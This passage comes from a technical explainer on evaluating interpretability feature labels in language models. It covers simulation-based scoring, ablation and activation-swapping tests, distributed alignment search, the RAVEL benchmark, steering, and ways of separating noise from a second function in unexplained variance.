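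Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, read 32-token passages along with the description of a latent, and predicted whether the latent was active on the last token. Its *sensitivity*, the share of active latents that it identified, was 42% with descriptions based on passages from across the whole activation range and 34% with descriptions based on only the most strongly activating passages. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 44%. Telling the small model each description's fuzzing score raised its sensitivity to 58%, and telling it the detection score raised it to 57%, perhaps because it could then discount bad descriptions. Fine-tuning the small model for the task made it better at recognising inactive latents but lowered its sensitivity to 28%.

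Missing half the active latents need not ruin the output, because a few strong latents have most of the effect on it. EleutherAI ran 100 passages through the network with only the strongest 20% of active latents, at their true activations. The predictions diverged from the original network's by the same order of magnitude as with the full SAE. When EleutherAI chose which latents to keep at random, it needed most of them for a similar result. The simulator found strong latents more often than weak ones, but even on passages where it identified over half the active latents, the divergence could exceed 10 if it missed some of the strongest. At a divergence of 10, the network would give a typical continuation a probability tens of thousands of times too low.

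The simulator's *specificity*, the share of inactive latents that it correctly predicted to be inactive, was above 90%. This is far too low because so many latents are inactive. An error rate of 10% switches on about 13,000 latents that should be off, when only about 50 should be on. A specificity of 99.9% would still switch on about 130 latents wrongly, and 99.99% about 13. EleutherAI estimates that the text would become coherent somewhere in this range.

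Raising the probability threshold did not solve the problem. When EleutherAI counted a latent as active if the simulator gave it a probability above 50%, about 9,000 latents qualified on each token. They included 40% of the truly active ones, so roughly one in 450 of those counted was truly active. With a threshold of 99.9%, about 170 latents remained, and they included an active one only 1% of the time.

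For latents already known to be active, the simulator predicted the strength of the activation on a scale from 0 to 9. Its ratings had correlations of 0.16 to 0.21 with the real activations, and about 0.1 with their rank within the latent's own range. At the highest correlation, 0.21, the ratings explain about 4% of the variance in the real activations. Descriptions based on top passages predicted strength slightly better than descriptions based on the full range, but were worse at finding active latents.

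These tests are all easier than the real task. When EleutherAI measured the effect of missed latents, it supplied the true activations and left out false alarms. The best possible result was the performance of the network running on the SAE's own reconstruction, which is already worse than that of the original network. EleutherAI cites a finding that inserting an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised the loss as much as training with 90% less compute would have.

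False positives would also be a problem when replacing a single latent. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, an average latent from this SAE is active on about 4. With a specificity of 90%, the simulator would wrongly predict that it is active on about 1,000 others. Inserting the latent's usual active value on all of them would do about 260 times as much damage as mean ablation, under the benchmark's assumptions. Rescaling would prevent this by shrinking nearly every prediction to the mean, but the score would then be close to zero.

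### Goodfire's simulation of strong activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges et al., November 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports much better results for the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this *mixture-of-experts* model has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. AI research agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each one. A judge model then used each description in three tests.

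Detection, at which the judge was 95% accurate against random text, requires only recognising a passage that activates the neuron, whereas *input synthesis* required the judge to write one. The texts it wrote made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, because a corpus that large offers many chances for a stronger activation. But a description can pass while naming only one of a neuron's triggers. For version B of the French direction, a writer told "French legal prose" would reach the top value of 6.2 and never discover that English contracts also raise the activation. It is also hard to use synthesis to distinguish French from accented letters, because any French the judge writes will contain many accented letters.

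The third test was simulation. The judge predicted the activation token by token, and its predictions recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against a ceiling on how much damage the test could restore. The ceiling makes this a different quantity from an ordinary ablation score. In symbols, it is

$$\frac{D_{\text{ablated}} - D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{ablated}} - D_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

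where $D_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the damage that would remain even if the simulation were as good as the test allows. Tigges and colleagues simulate only strong activations. For a test like that, a natural ceiling is a run in which the neuron has its true activations in the strong range and stays ablated elsewhere. The simulator is then not penalised for weak activations that it never had to predict.

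The share of the total damage recovered depends on how much of it perfect predictions could undo. If they could undo 90%, 73% of that would be 66% of the total. If they could undo only half, it would be 37%. Oikarinen and Weng's 7% is a share of the total damage from mean ablation, and they measure damage differently, so the 73% and 7% cannot be compared directly.

The strong range is the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations. Tigges and colleagues leave out weaker activations because they are harder to describe and appear to matter less, since loss rises by only 2.9% without most of them.

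Oikarinen and Weng found only 10% of a channel's effect in the top 2% of images, which seems to contradict this result, but the networks and measures are very different. Adding up absolute changes in loss gives a lot of weight to small, frequent changes, even if they cancel on average. For a normally distributed activation, the most extreme 6% of inputs account for 17% of the total absolute distance from the mean but 32% of the total squared distance. Heavier tails would concentrate the effect further. Oikarinen and Weng also ranked images from highest to lowest activation, so images with strongly negative activations would have been at the bottom of their list.

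How much of the effect lies in strong activations also depends on the language model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model and exclude its *shared expert*, a block that every token passes through. Goodfire's rule keeps 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Counting the shared expert, which the rule leaves intact, raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together would require keeping only 12% for the same rise in loss.

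The same post reports tests on 23 open models. Among the Gemma 3 models, which send every token through all their neurons, the smallest had to keep 38% of its neurons on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, and the largest had to keep 21.5%. A simulation restricted to the top and bottom 3% would probably miss more of the effect in these models than in Goodfire's.

The choice of text could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents the results came from and suggested testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreak prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail on these inputs, which matter most to researchers looking for unexpected behaviour.

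### One neuron and a whole layer

EleutherAI's failure and Goodfire's success are compatible because they concern different tasks. The first difference is how often the units are active. An average latent in EleutherAI's SAE is active on about 0.04% of tokens, while a neuron in Qwen is, by definition, in its strong range on about 6% of the tokens it processes, more than 150 times as often. If a description wrongly predicted activation on 5% of the remaining tokens, these false alarms would outnumber the latent's true activations by over 100 to 1, but would be slightly fewer than the neuron's true activations.

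EleutherAI also needed a prediction for every latent on every token, including the weak activations that Llama identified least often. Goodfire's score covers only the range where a neuron's activations are easiest to describe.

The largest difference is between replacing one feature and replacing all of them. Suppose ablating any one of 1,000 neurons causes a divergence of 0.001, and simulation recovers 73% of it. The remaining 0.00027 is hardly noticeable. If the damage simply adds up, ablating all 1,000 causes a divergence of 1.0, and simulating them all leaves a divergence of 0.27. Simulation still recovers 73%, but the network's predictions are now clearly worse.

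Real errors could add up faster than this. A simulator that mistakes Catalan for French will make the same mistake for every feature related to French. If ten such errors of equal size shift the output in the same direction, the combined shift is ten times as large as one alone, and the divergence is up to a hundred times as large. A good score for single neurons is therefore weak evidence that descriptions could replace a layer. EleutherAI's result also does little to show that the description of any particular latent is wrong.

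The simulators and descriptions also differed. EleutherAI used Llama models that are now far behind the best and wrote its descriptions from sample passages, whereas Goodfire's agents could run experiments. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better descriptions and simulators rather than from choosing neurons over latents. Separating these causes would require running the same test on neurons and latents, with the same simulator, while replacing more and more of them in one layer.

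Another approach describes a layer's whole activation vector at once, without splitting it into features. In work on Claude Opus 4.6 published in 2026 in Transformer Circuits Thread, the journal of Anthropic's interpretability researchers, one model writes an explanation of the vector and another reconstructs the vector from the explanation. The researchers can then edit the explanation, reconstruct a vector from each version, and use the difference between the two vectors to steer the network. In a toy setting, this changed which responses Opus 4.6 expected to earn a reward. However, the explanations sometimes contain false claims about the text the network is reading, so a successful edit supports only the part of the explanation that the researchers changed.

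## Setting the activation to the mean of the other class

Replacing a French token's activation with the French mean leaves its label unchanged. A good recovery score therefore shows that the label preserves the information the network needs, but not how the network uses it. To test this, a tester sets a non-French token's activation to the French mean. If the feature is correctly named, the output should become more French and otherwise stay the same.

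The tester should write down the expected change before running the edit. If an English sentence about a contract would continue with "signed", the edit should move probability to "signé" and other French words that fit the sentence, not to Spanish words or a new topic. The tester can compare the result with the network's prediction for a French translation of the sentence. The text should also leave both languages possible. In the middle of a long English paragraph, the rest of the layer's vector still indicates English, so the network may continue in English even if it uses the direction. The end of a sentence in a bilingual document is a better place to test.

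### Setting and shifting

*Setting* replaces the activation with the mean of the target class. *Shifting* adds the difference between the two class means to the activation:

$$a'_{\text{set}} = \mu_{\text{French}}, \qquad a'_{\text{shift}} = a + (\mu_{\text{French}} - \mu_{\text{other}})$$

In version B, a token from an English contract has an activation of 2.2. Setting raises it to 5.0 and shifting to 6.2. Shifting keeps the leftover of +1.2 that comes from legal prose, while setting removes it.

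In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) analyse a third edit, *reflection*, which moves an activation to the same distance on the other side of a fixed point. The table shows all three edits applied to version B in both directions. For reflection, the fixed point is the midpoint between the class means, 3.0.

| Text | Original | Set to the other mean | Shifted by 4.0 | Reflected through 3.0 |
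|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not French, legal | 2.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Not French, other | −0.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| French, legal | 6.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| French, other | 3.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

Shifting gives an English contract exactly the activation of a French contract. Reflection gives it the activation of non-legal French text, so it changes both properties. Setting the activation to the mean of the other class gives the contract a value that no token in version B has.

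The effect of an edit also depends on which point it leaves fixed. Gaintseva and colleagues derive the smallest affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that reverses the covariance between the label and the activations. For a single activation, this edit is a reflection through the overall mean, 1.8. When 20% of tokens are French, it moves the average non-French token only from 1.0 to 2.6, far below the French mean. The edit swaps the two class means only if the classes are equally common.

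If later layers ignore the leftover, setting and shifting should have the same effect on the output. Suppose instead that later layers respond only to activations above 5.5, as they would to detect French legal prose. Setting then has no effect on any English token, while shifting triggers the response on the legal ones. Running both edits reveals this difference, which a tester who only used setting would miss.

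Both edits are large, with an average squared change for a non-French token of 16.00 for shifting and 17.44 for setting, compared with 1.44 for replacing activations with the mean of their own class. The square law for small changes may therefore fail here, so a tester should repeat the shift at half its size to see whether the output changes gradually or jumps.

### Why moving the mean can be enough

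*LEACE* (2023) proves that moving the mean is enough to change the label for any later computation that reads it linearly, even though French and English activations can differ in more than their means. A linear predictor of the label takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and adds a constant. Such predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean vector. This holds when performance is measured by convex loss functions, which include squared error and the cross-entropy loss used to train language models.

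If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant prediction under a convex loss. Convexity ensures that replacing all the predictions within a class by their average cannot raise the average loss. Because the predictor is linear, that average is its prediction for the class's mean vector. When the means are equal, the averaged prediction is the same for every class, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the original predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy loss than any constant.

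Shifting all non-French tokens by 4.0 gives both classes a mean of 5.0 along the direction $d$. A linear predictor that uses only this activation then cannot distinguish the edited tokens from French ones. But French and English vectors may also have different means along other directions, which the edit does not change, so the output might become only partly French even if the label is right. To check for this, the tester can shift the whole vector by the difference between the two mean vectors and measure how much of the resulting effect the shift along $d$ produces alone.

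*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) shows that shifting is also the smallest affine edit, by average squared change, that gives one class the mean of another. For one activation, the average change has to be 4.0, and the average squared change can't be less than the square of that, 16.00. Shifting reaches this minimum, and setting exceeds it by 1.44, the leftover variance that it removes.

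They also explain why removing a concept is different from switching it. If an edit removes toxicity from a model's representations, the model may lose the ability to tell toxic text from harmless text, and might even produce more toxic text. Similarly, mean-ablating the French direction makes French and English tokens look the same without making either look French.

Later layers are not linear, so equal means may not be enough for them. After setting, every edited token has an activation of exactly 5.0, while real French tokens vary around it, and a nonlinear computation could detect the difference. Shifting preserves the spread, which works in the French example because both classes have the same variance. When the variances differ, Singh and colleagues match them too. For a single activation, their edit is

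$$a' = \mu_{\text{French}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{French}}}{\sigma_{\text{other}}}\,(a - \mu_{\text{other}})$$

If French activations had a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1.2, this would change 2.2 to 5.6.

Even a linear score can retain some information after the means match, because it may still rank one group above the other (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). Suppose all French tokens have an activation of 5.0, while nine in ten edited English tokens have 4.0 and the tenth has 14.0. Both means are 5.0, but the French token has the higher activation in 90% of French–English pairs.

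### Swapping activations between paired inputs

Instead of a class mean, the tester can use the activation from a real input of the other class. The network processes a *base* input, whose output the tester wants to change, and a *source* input, which supplies the new activation:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})\,d$$

Researchers call this an *interchange intervention* or *activation patching*. One argument for it, noted in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is that it only uses values a component would actually take. Each value is realistic on its own, but its combination with the rest of the base vector may never occur naturally.

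A swap is easiest to interpret when the two inputs differ only in the concept. Such pairs are hard to find for French, because a translation usually has a different number of tokens in a different order, but much easier to find for grammatical gender in English. Fabien Roger used pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is" to test directions in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 4,096 dimensions per layer.

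Roger measured success on a logarithmic scale. If the expected token has a probability of 0.0001 without the swap and 0.01 in the best case, a swap that raises it to 0.001 counts as 50% successful. The training sentences were simple, like "She took", which should lead to "her". In harder test sentences, the model had to continue "Arden loves to dance, but" with the pronoun that fits the stereotype.

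Ordinary probes for gender found directions that performed almost as badly in swaps as the difference between the output vectors for "she" and "he". The direction that best predicts a label can therefore differ from the one the network uses. An existing method called RLACE did much better. It looks for a direction whose removal prevents linear classifiers from separating the classes. The direction it found also worked on the harder sentences and, to some extent, on French ones.

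Roger's own method, *Causal Direction Extraction*, trains the direction on the swap itself, using gradient descent to minimise the KL divergence, in both directions, between the prediction after the swap and the prediction for the source sentence. It slightly outperformed RLACE on gender, but Roger later gave this comparison less weight because RLACE's results varied from run to run. The method did not work well for the American political left and right, and worked only somewhat for whether the facts in a prompt were true.

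Some of Roger's controls would be useful in any swap test. One measures the effect of a gender direction on unrelated tasks. Another repeats the search in different layers. If the method finds an abstract concept in the first or last layer, the swap is probably just exchanging one input or output word for another. Roger also warns that if the paired sentences differ in other ways, a failed swap doesn't prove the direction is wrong, because the rest of the vector may carry information the prediction depends on.

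Two later experiments reduced Roger's confidence in the method. It performed much worse on ordinary web text with automatically swapped names and pronouns, while ablation based on the difference in class means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on gender-bias benchmarks. The original success was therefore partly specific to short, hand-written sentences.

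### Swapping the neurons that GPT-4 explained

Huang and colleagues tested the explanations GPT-4 wrote for neurons by observation and by intervention. In the observational test, the explanations had an average F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers trained a linear probe on 16 neurons at once. The probe's F1 score was 0.73 with the neurons whose explanations best matched the concept and 0.69 with random neurons.

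The interventions required tasks whose answer depends on the concept. For example, a model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The tests covered a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, which together account for about 80,000 of the explanations, or 27%. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs in the past tense and naming capitals.

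For each concept, Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to it. They then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%, and counted how often the output changed to the expected answer. Neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as randomly chosen ones on most tasks, with the exception of numbers, where they did better.

Swapping neurons chosen because their activations followed the relevant tokens had a far larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer, so the explanations probably didn't fail only because the neurons had no influence on the task. But 20% of a layer is hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. When many neurons encode a concept together, the answer staying the same after one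 is swapped is only weak evidence that the explanation of that neuron is wrong.

### Searching for directions that can be swapped

If a concept is spread over many neurons, the tester can look for a direction that combines them. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, does this with gradient descent. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement, such as "compare the first two inputs, compare the last two, then compare the results". The algorithm predicts how the output should change when one of its intermediate values changes. DAS then looks for directions in the network where swaps have the predicted effects:

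$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top\big(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors. When $R$ has one row, this is the same swap that Roger used. The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Geiger and colleagues show why the choice of directions matters with a tiny network that computes "P and Q". Its two hidden neurons mix the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are 1 for true and 0 for false:

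$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. Suppose P is false and Q is true in the base input, and both are true in the source input. If $h_1$ represents P, replacing its base value with its source value should make the answer true. The swap changes $h_1$ from −0.34 to 0.60, but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays false. Rotating the two neurons by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate then raises the total to 0.08, and the answer becomes true. Someone who tested only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent P separately.

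DAS reached 100% accuracy in two larger tests but found different things in each. In the first, a network had to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal. It represented "the first two are equal" without storing the objects in the same directions. In the second, a language model had to judge whether one sentence implied another that differed by one word. DAS found directions that behaved like "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal", but these directions actually stored the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. Swapping the pair of words also swaps the relation, so a perfect score does not by itself show that a direction encodes the named concept rather than information from which the network can compute it.

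### Changing one attribute and leaving others alone

The label "French text" also implies that the edit should leave other properties unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that scores both whether an edit changes the intended property and whether it leaves others unchanged. The benchmark uses five kinds of entities, such as cities and verbs, and at least four attributes for each. If a set of directions encodes a city's continent, replacing the activation along those directions for Paris with that for Tokyo should make the model complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". After the same edit, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

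The *cause score* is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The *isolation score* is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. RAVEL averages the two into a *disentanglement score*. An edit that does nothing has an isolation score of 100% on questions that the model answers correctly, so its disentanglement score is at least 50%. The two separate scores are therefore more informative than their average.

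On Llama 2 7B, SAE latents scored 48.6% on entities not seen in training, DAS scored 56.5%, and *multi-task DAS*, which is trained on both goals at once, scored 60.1%. SAE reconstruction errors can change answers by themselves, which may explain part of the SAEs' lower score. All the supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. If every method fails on the same pair, the network may store the two attributes together, in which case a label that mentions only one of them is incomplete.

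*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a second network to choose both the tokens and the directions to swap. The table compares it with multi-task DAS on Llama 3 8B.

| Entity type | Cause, multi-task DAS | Isolation, multi-task DAS | Cause, HyperDAS | Isolation, HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8% | 77.9% | 70.8% | 93.9% |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0% | 93.5% | 55.4% | 95.1% |
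| Occupation | 50.7% | 88.1% | 50.4% | 99.1% |
| Physical object | 85.0% | 97.9% | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| Verb | 74.3% | 79.6% | 93.0% | 98.9% |

The average disentanglement score rose from 76.0% to 84.7%. For Nobel laureates and occupations, however, all the improvement came from better isolation, and HyperDAS still failed to change the target attribute in almost half of the swaps. These results are for groups of 128 directions, and a single direction would probably have a lower cause score because most attributes in RAVEL have many possible values.

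A flexible search can insert information into the network instead of finding what is already there. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this with HyperDAS, which reached a disentanglement score of about 94% when it could blend the vectors of many tokens but failed entirely when it had to match tokens one to one. They therefore limited what the method could combine. Even so, a swap may succeed through a route that the network does not normally use.

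SAE latents have continued to do worse than supervised directions on most of these tests. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was best at locating concepts and that SAE latents did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports substantial further gains from nonlinear methods. This suggests that some concepts do not lie along fixed directions, although nonlinear methods also have more freedom to fit the test.

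Tests of SAEs on RAVEL usually involve some supervision as well. *SAEBench* (2025) trains a mask to select which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, so the score measures the best selection it can find, not the latents' labels. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the text, reports a cause score of 0.6, about twice that of other SAEs with similar sparsity. *C²R* (2026) made SAEs less likely to split one concept across several latents, but its RAVEL score was about the same as the baseline's, so less splitting does not necessarily give better control over single attributes.

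### Comparing edits of equal strength

One edit can seem more effective than another simply because it is larger. To show that the French direction is special, the tester has to compare it with random directions at equal strength, which can be defined in several ways. The tester can give every shift the same length, here 4.0 units, or equalize divergence by adjusting each shift until it changes the network's prediction by the same total amount. If the output is a quarter as sensitive to a random direction, then by the square law the random shift must be 8.0 units long to match the divergence of the French shift.

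Comparing directions at equal length tests whether the French direction has an unusually large effect, and comparing them at equal divergence tests whether its effect is unusually specific to French.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, found that this choice can change the result. They copied the activations of a group of SAE latents from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, and checked whether the model's preference between "is" and "are" changed. They then recalculated these activations with a different method that reconstructed the layer's vector at least as well, and used the new values for a second edit.

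The original edit reversed Llama 3.1 8B's preference on 175 of 304 new inputs. When the researchers gave the second edit the same total length, it failed to reverse 11 of those 175 and reversed one other. When they matched the divergence instead, the second edit's result agreed with the original edit's on every input. The average difference between the two edits' effects was 0.181 logits with equal length and 0.021 with equal divergence.

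Matching divergence was not always better. On 24 inputs where the model chose between "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the smallest average difference, 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching divergence. The sample is small, but it shows that a tester should report which quantity was held equal. Zhang and colleagues also warn that matching divergence uses the model's output on the same inputs being tested. They treat it as a way to diagnose disagreement between edits, not as evidence that either edit reveals the model's real mechanism.

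### Do well-explained features steer better?

*Steering* pushes a model's output towards a concept by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations as it generates text. It is a less strict version of the shift test, because the user can choose any strength that works. If names described features' effects on the output, SAEs with better explanations should also be better for steering.

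Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared interpretability with steering performance across 90 SAEs trained on three language models. To measure interpretability, they had a judge model predict from each latent's description which passages would activate it. To measure steering, they had a judge rate whether the generated text contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a latent that filled the text with the concept but made it unreadable would score badly.

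Kendall's tau, which measures rank agreement, was 0.298 between the two scores, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there were no ties, the SAE with better explanations also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Tau was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, though the interval for the latter group included zero.

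The agreement may be weak because many latents describe the input well but barely affect the output. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents that strongly changed how confident the model was about the next token. This improved steering scores by 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the agreement between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. The comparisons were between whole SAEs, so they do not show how well a latent's description predicts its effect. For a single feature such as the French direction, the tester still has to make the edit and measure the change in the output.

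## Telling noise from a second function in the unexplained variance

The French label leaves 36% of the direction's variance unexplained, whether that 36% is noise (version A) or follows legal prose (version B). If later layers respond in proportion to each activation, the two versions also have the same recovery score. A tester has to study the leftover, which is the difference between each activation and the mean of its class, to tell the versions apart.

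### Where the leftover comes from

A trained network normally computes the same activation each time it processes the same text, apart from rounding, so something in the text causes every fluctuation, even in version A. Calling the fluctuations noise means they are unrelated to what later layers use the direction for.

One likely cause is *interference* from other features. If the feature vectors in a layer are not perpendicular, each active feature slightly changes the projections onto the others. Suppose 100 independent features each have a variance of 1.44 along their own directions and a cosine of 0.1 with the French direction. Together they add 100 × 0.1² × 1.44 = 1.44 to the variance along the French direction, which is the whole leftover in version A. The text fully determines this leftover, but no short description fits it because 100 features each contribute a small part.

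Some kinds of feature may have more interference than others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks compress many features into the residual stream but not into their neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and compressing features everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, noise is a more plausible explanation of the unexplained variance for a residual-stream direction than for a neuron.

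Activations can also vary with context in ways that are easy to describe but have no function, because no later layer uses them. For example, the activation along the French direction might rise slowly over a long document. Mislabeled tokens also add to the unexplained variance.

The leftover variance can also reflect how strongly the concept is present. In a version C, the activation might be 6.2 on tokens deep inside a French document, 3.8 on French tokens that follow only a few French words, 2.2 on English full of French loanwords, and −0.2 on other English. If each group is as large as its counterpart in version B, all the statistics are the same as in version B. But in version C the direction encodes only French, and the only mistake is treating French as yes or no.

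Real neurons have weak activations that could fit this pattern. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to him, and a *Titanic* neuron that activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Whether these weak activations reflect weaker degrees of one concept or separate concepts depends partly on how broadly someone defines the concept.

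### Noise ceilings

Neuroscientists can measure noise directly by presenting the same stimulus many times. They define the signal as the average response to a stimulus and the noise as the variation between repeats. *The shuffle estimator for explainable variance in fMRI experiments* (2014) defines *explainable variance* as the share of the total variance that comes from the signal. This share sets a *noise ceiling*, the most that any model of the stimulus could explain. The gap between a model's score and the ceiling shows how much a better model could improve on it.

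This definition of noise is practical and does not imply that the noise is meaningless. Kay, Prince and Gebhart (2025) mention in *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* that many researchers believe the noise reflects important aspects of brain function.

To estimate the repeatable variance, a tester can write two variants of each text that differ only in details that shouldn't matter, such as names, dates and choice of words. The estimate is the covariance between the activations at matching words in the two variants. Repeating the same text wouldn't help, because the network would produce the same activation each time and the ceiling on explained variance would be 1.

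In version B, both variants of a contract are legal prose, so the covariance is 4.00 and the ceiling is 4.00 / 4.00 = 1.00. The French label explains 0.64, leaving 0.36 that a better explanation could account for. In version A, if the interference comes from the details that changed, the covariance is 2.56 and the ceiling is 0.64, which the French label already reaches.

The result depends on which details the tester changes. If the tester rewrites the contract as a chat message for the second variant, the legal pattern in version B doesn't repeat, so it looks like noise. A pattern that no later layer uses, such as a slow rise over the document, still looks like signal because it appears in both variants. A high ceiling therefore shows that the unexplained variance contains something stable, but not that the network uses it.

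### Comparing the output with the loss

The tester can check whether the network uses the unexplained variance by replacing each activation with its class mean, which removes that variance. The effects on the output and the loss together narrow down what the unexplained variance does.

| Output (divergence) | Loss | What the leftover does |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Later layers do not use it on these texts |
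| Changes | Does not rise | It acts as noise on balance, because it changes the predictions without improving them |
| Changes | Rises | It carries something useful, either a second function or the degree of the concept |

"Hardly changes" needs a standard of comparison. Under the assumptions behind the 0.64 benchmark, removing the leftover should cause 36% as much divergence as mean ablation. A much smaller divergence suggests that later layers do not use the leftover.

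The second row is possible only if the network's predictions are imperfect in a particular way. Let $r(t)$ be the true probability that the text continues with token $t$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the network's predictions before and after the edit. The average rise in loss is

$$\sum_t r(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + \sum_t \big(r(t)-p(t)\big)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

If the network's probabilities are exactly right, $r = p$ and the last term is zero. The loss then rises by the divergence, so any leftover that affects the output must be useful.

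Ordinary calibration is not enough for this. A network is calibrated if, for example, the tokens it gives a 30% probability occur 30% of the time. Suppose that later layers in version A have to predict whether the next word is French, which it is whenever the text is French. They read only the French direction, which has normally distributed noise, and give the best probability possible with that noise. These probabilities are calibrated, and the average loss is about 0.09. Replacing the activations with class means changes the output and lowers the loss to about 0.004, because the edit gives later layers the correct label, which the noise had partly hidden.

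Training pushes a network to ignore noise only where later layers can separate the noise from the signal. In this example they can't, because they receive the French signal and the noise as a single number.

### Resampling within a class

Replacing activations with class means removes the noise as well as any second function, and a network without its usual noise may work unusually well. *Within-class resampling* avoids this by replacing each activation with that of a random token with the same label, such as one French token's with another's. The values in each class keep their usual spread, but the leftover is no longer related to the text. In the guessing example, the loss stays at 0.09.

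This edit changes the activations more than class means do. The difference between two independent draws from a class has twice the variance of one draw, so the average squared change is 2 × 1.44 = 2.88. The matching reference replaces each activation with that of any random token, which gives 2 × 4.00 = 8.00. The benchmark for the recovery score is unchanged:

$$R = 1 - \frac{2.88}{8.00} = 0.64$$

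The reference has to use resampling too. Comparing within-class resampling with mean ablation would give 1 − 2.88/4.00 = 0.28, which would make the label look much worse than it is.

Resampling is also easier to interpret when later layers do not respond in proportion to changes in the activation. If the damage is the squared change in a quantity those layers compute from the activation, the recovery score equals the share of that quantity's variance that the label explains. If the later layers in version B detect French legal prose with a switch that turns on above 5.5, the switch is on for half of the French tokens and no others. The French label therefore partly predicts the switch, but the recovery score with class means was 0. Within-class resampling puts the switch in the wrong state on 10% of all tokens, compared with 18% for the reference, which gives a score of 0.44.

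### How much of the leftover is useful

The loss can show more than whether the leftover is useful. Suppose that a share $k$ of the leftover variance helps to predict the next token, and the rest is unrelated noise that later layers treat in the same way. If the square law holds and the predictions would be right without the noise, the extra loss is proportional to the squared distance between the leftover that later layers receive and its useful part. In units that cancel out, the calculation for the French direction is:

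| | Extra loss | Rise from the original | Divergence | Rise divided by divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | $(1-k) \times 1.44$ | – | – | – |
| Class means | $k \times 1.44$ | $(2k-1) \times 1.44$ | 1.44 | $2k-1$ |
| Within-class resampling | $(1+k) \times 1.44$ | $2k \times 1.44$ | 2.88 | $k$ |

With resampling, the rise in loss divided by the divergence estimates the useful share of the leftover, from 0 for pure noise to 1 if all of it is useful. With class means, the same ratio is −1 for pure noise and 0 when about half the leftover is useful, so a tester who sees no change in loss could easily miss a second function.

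### Causal scrubbing

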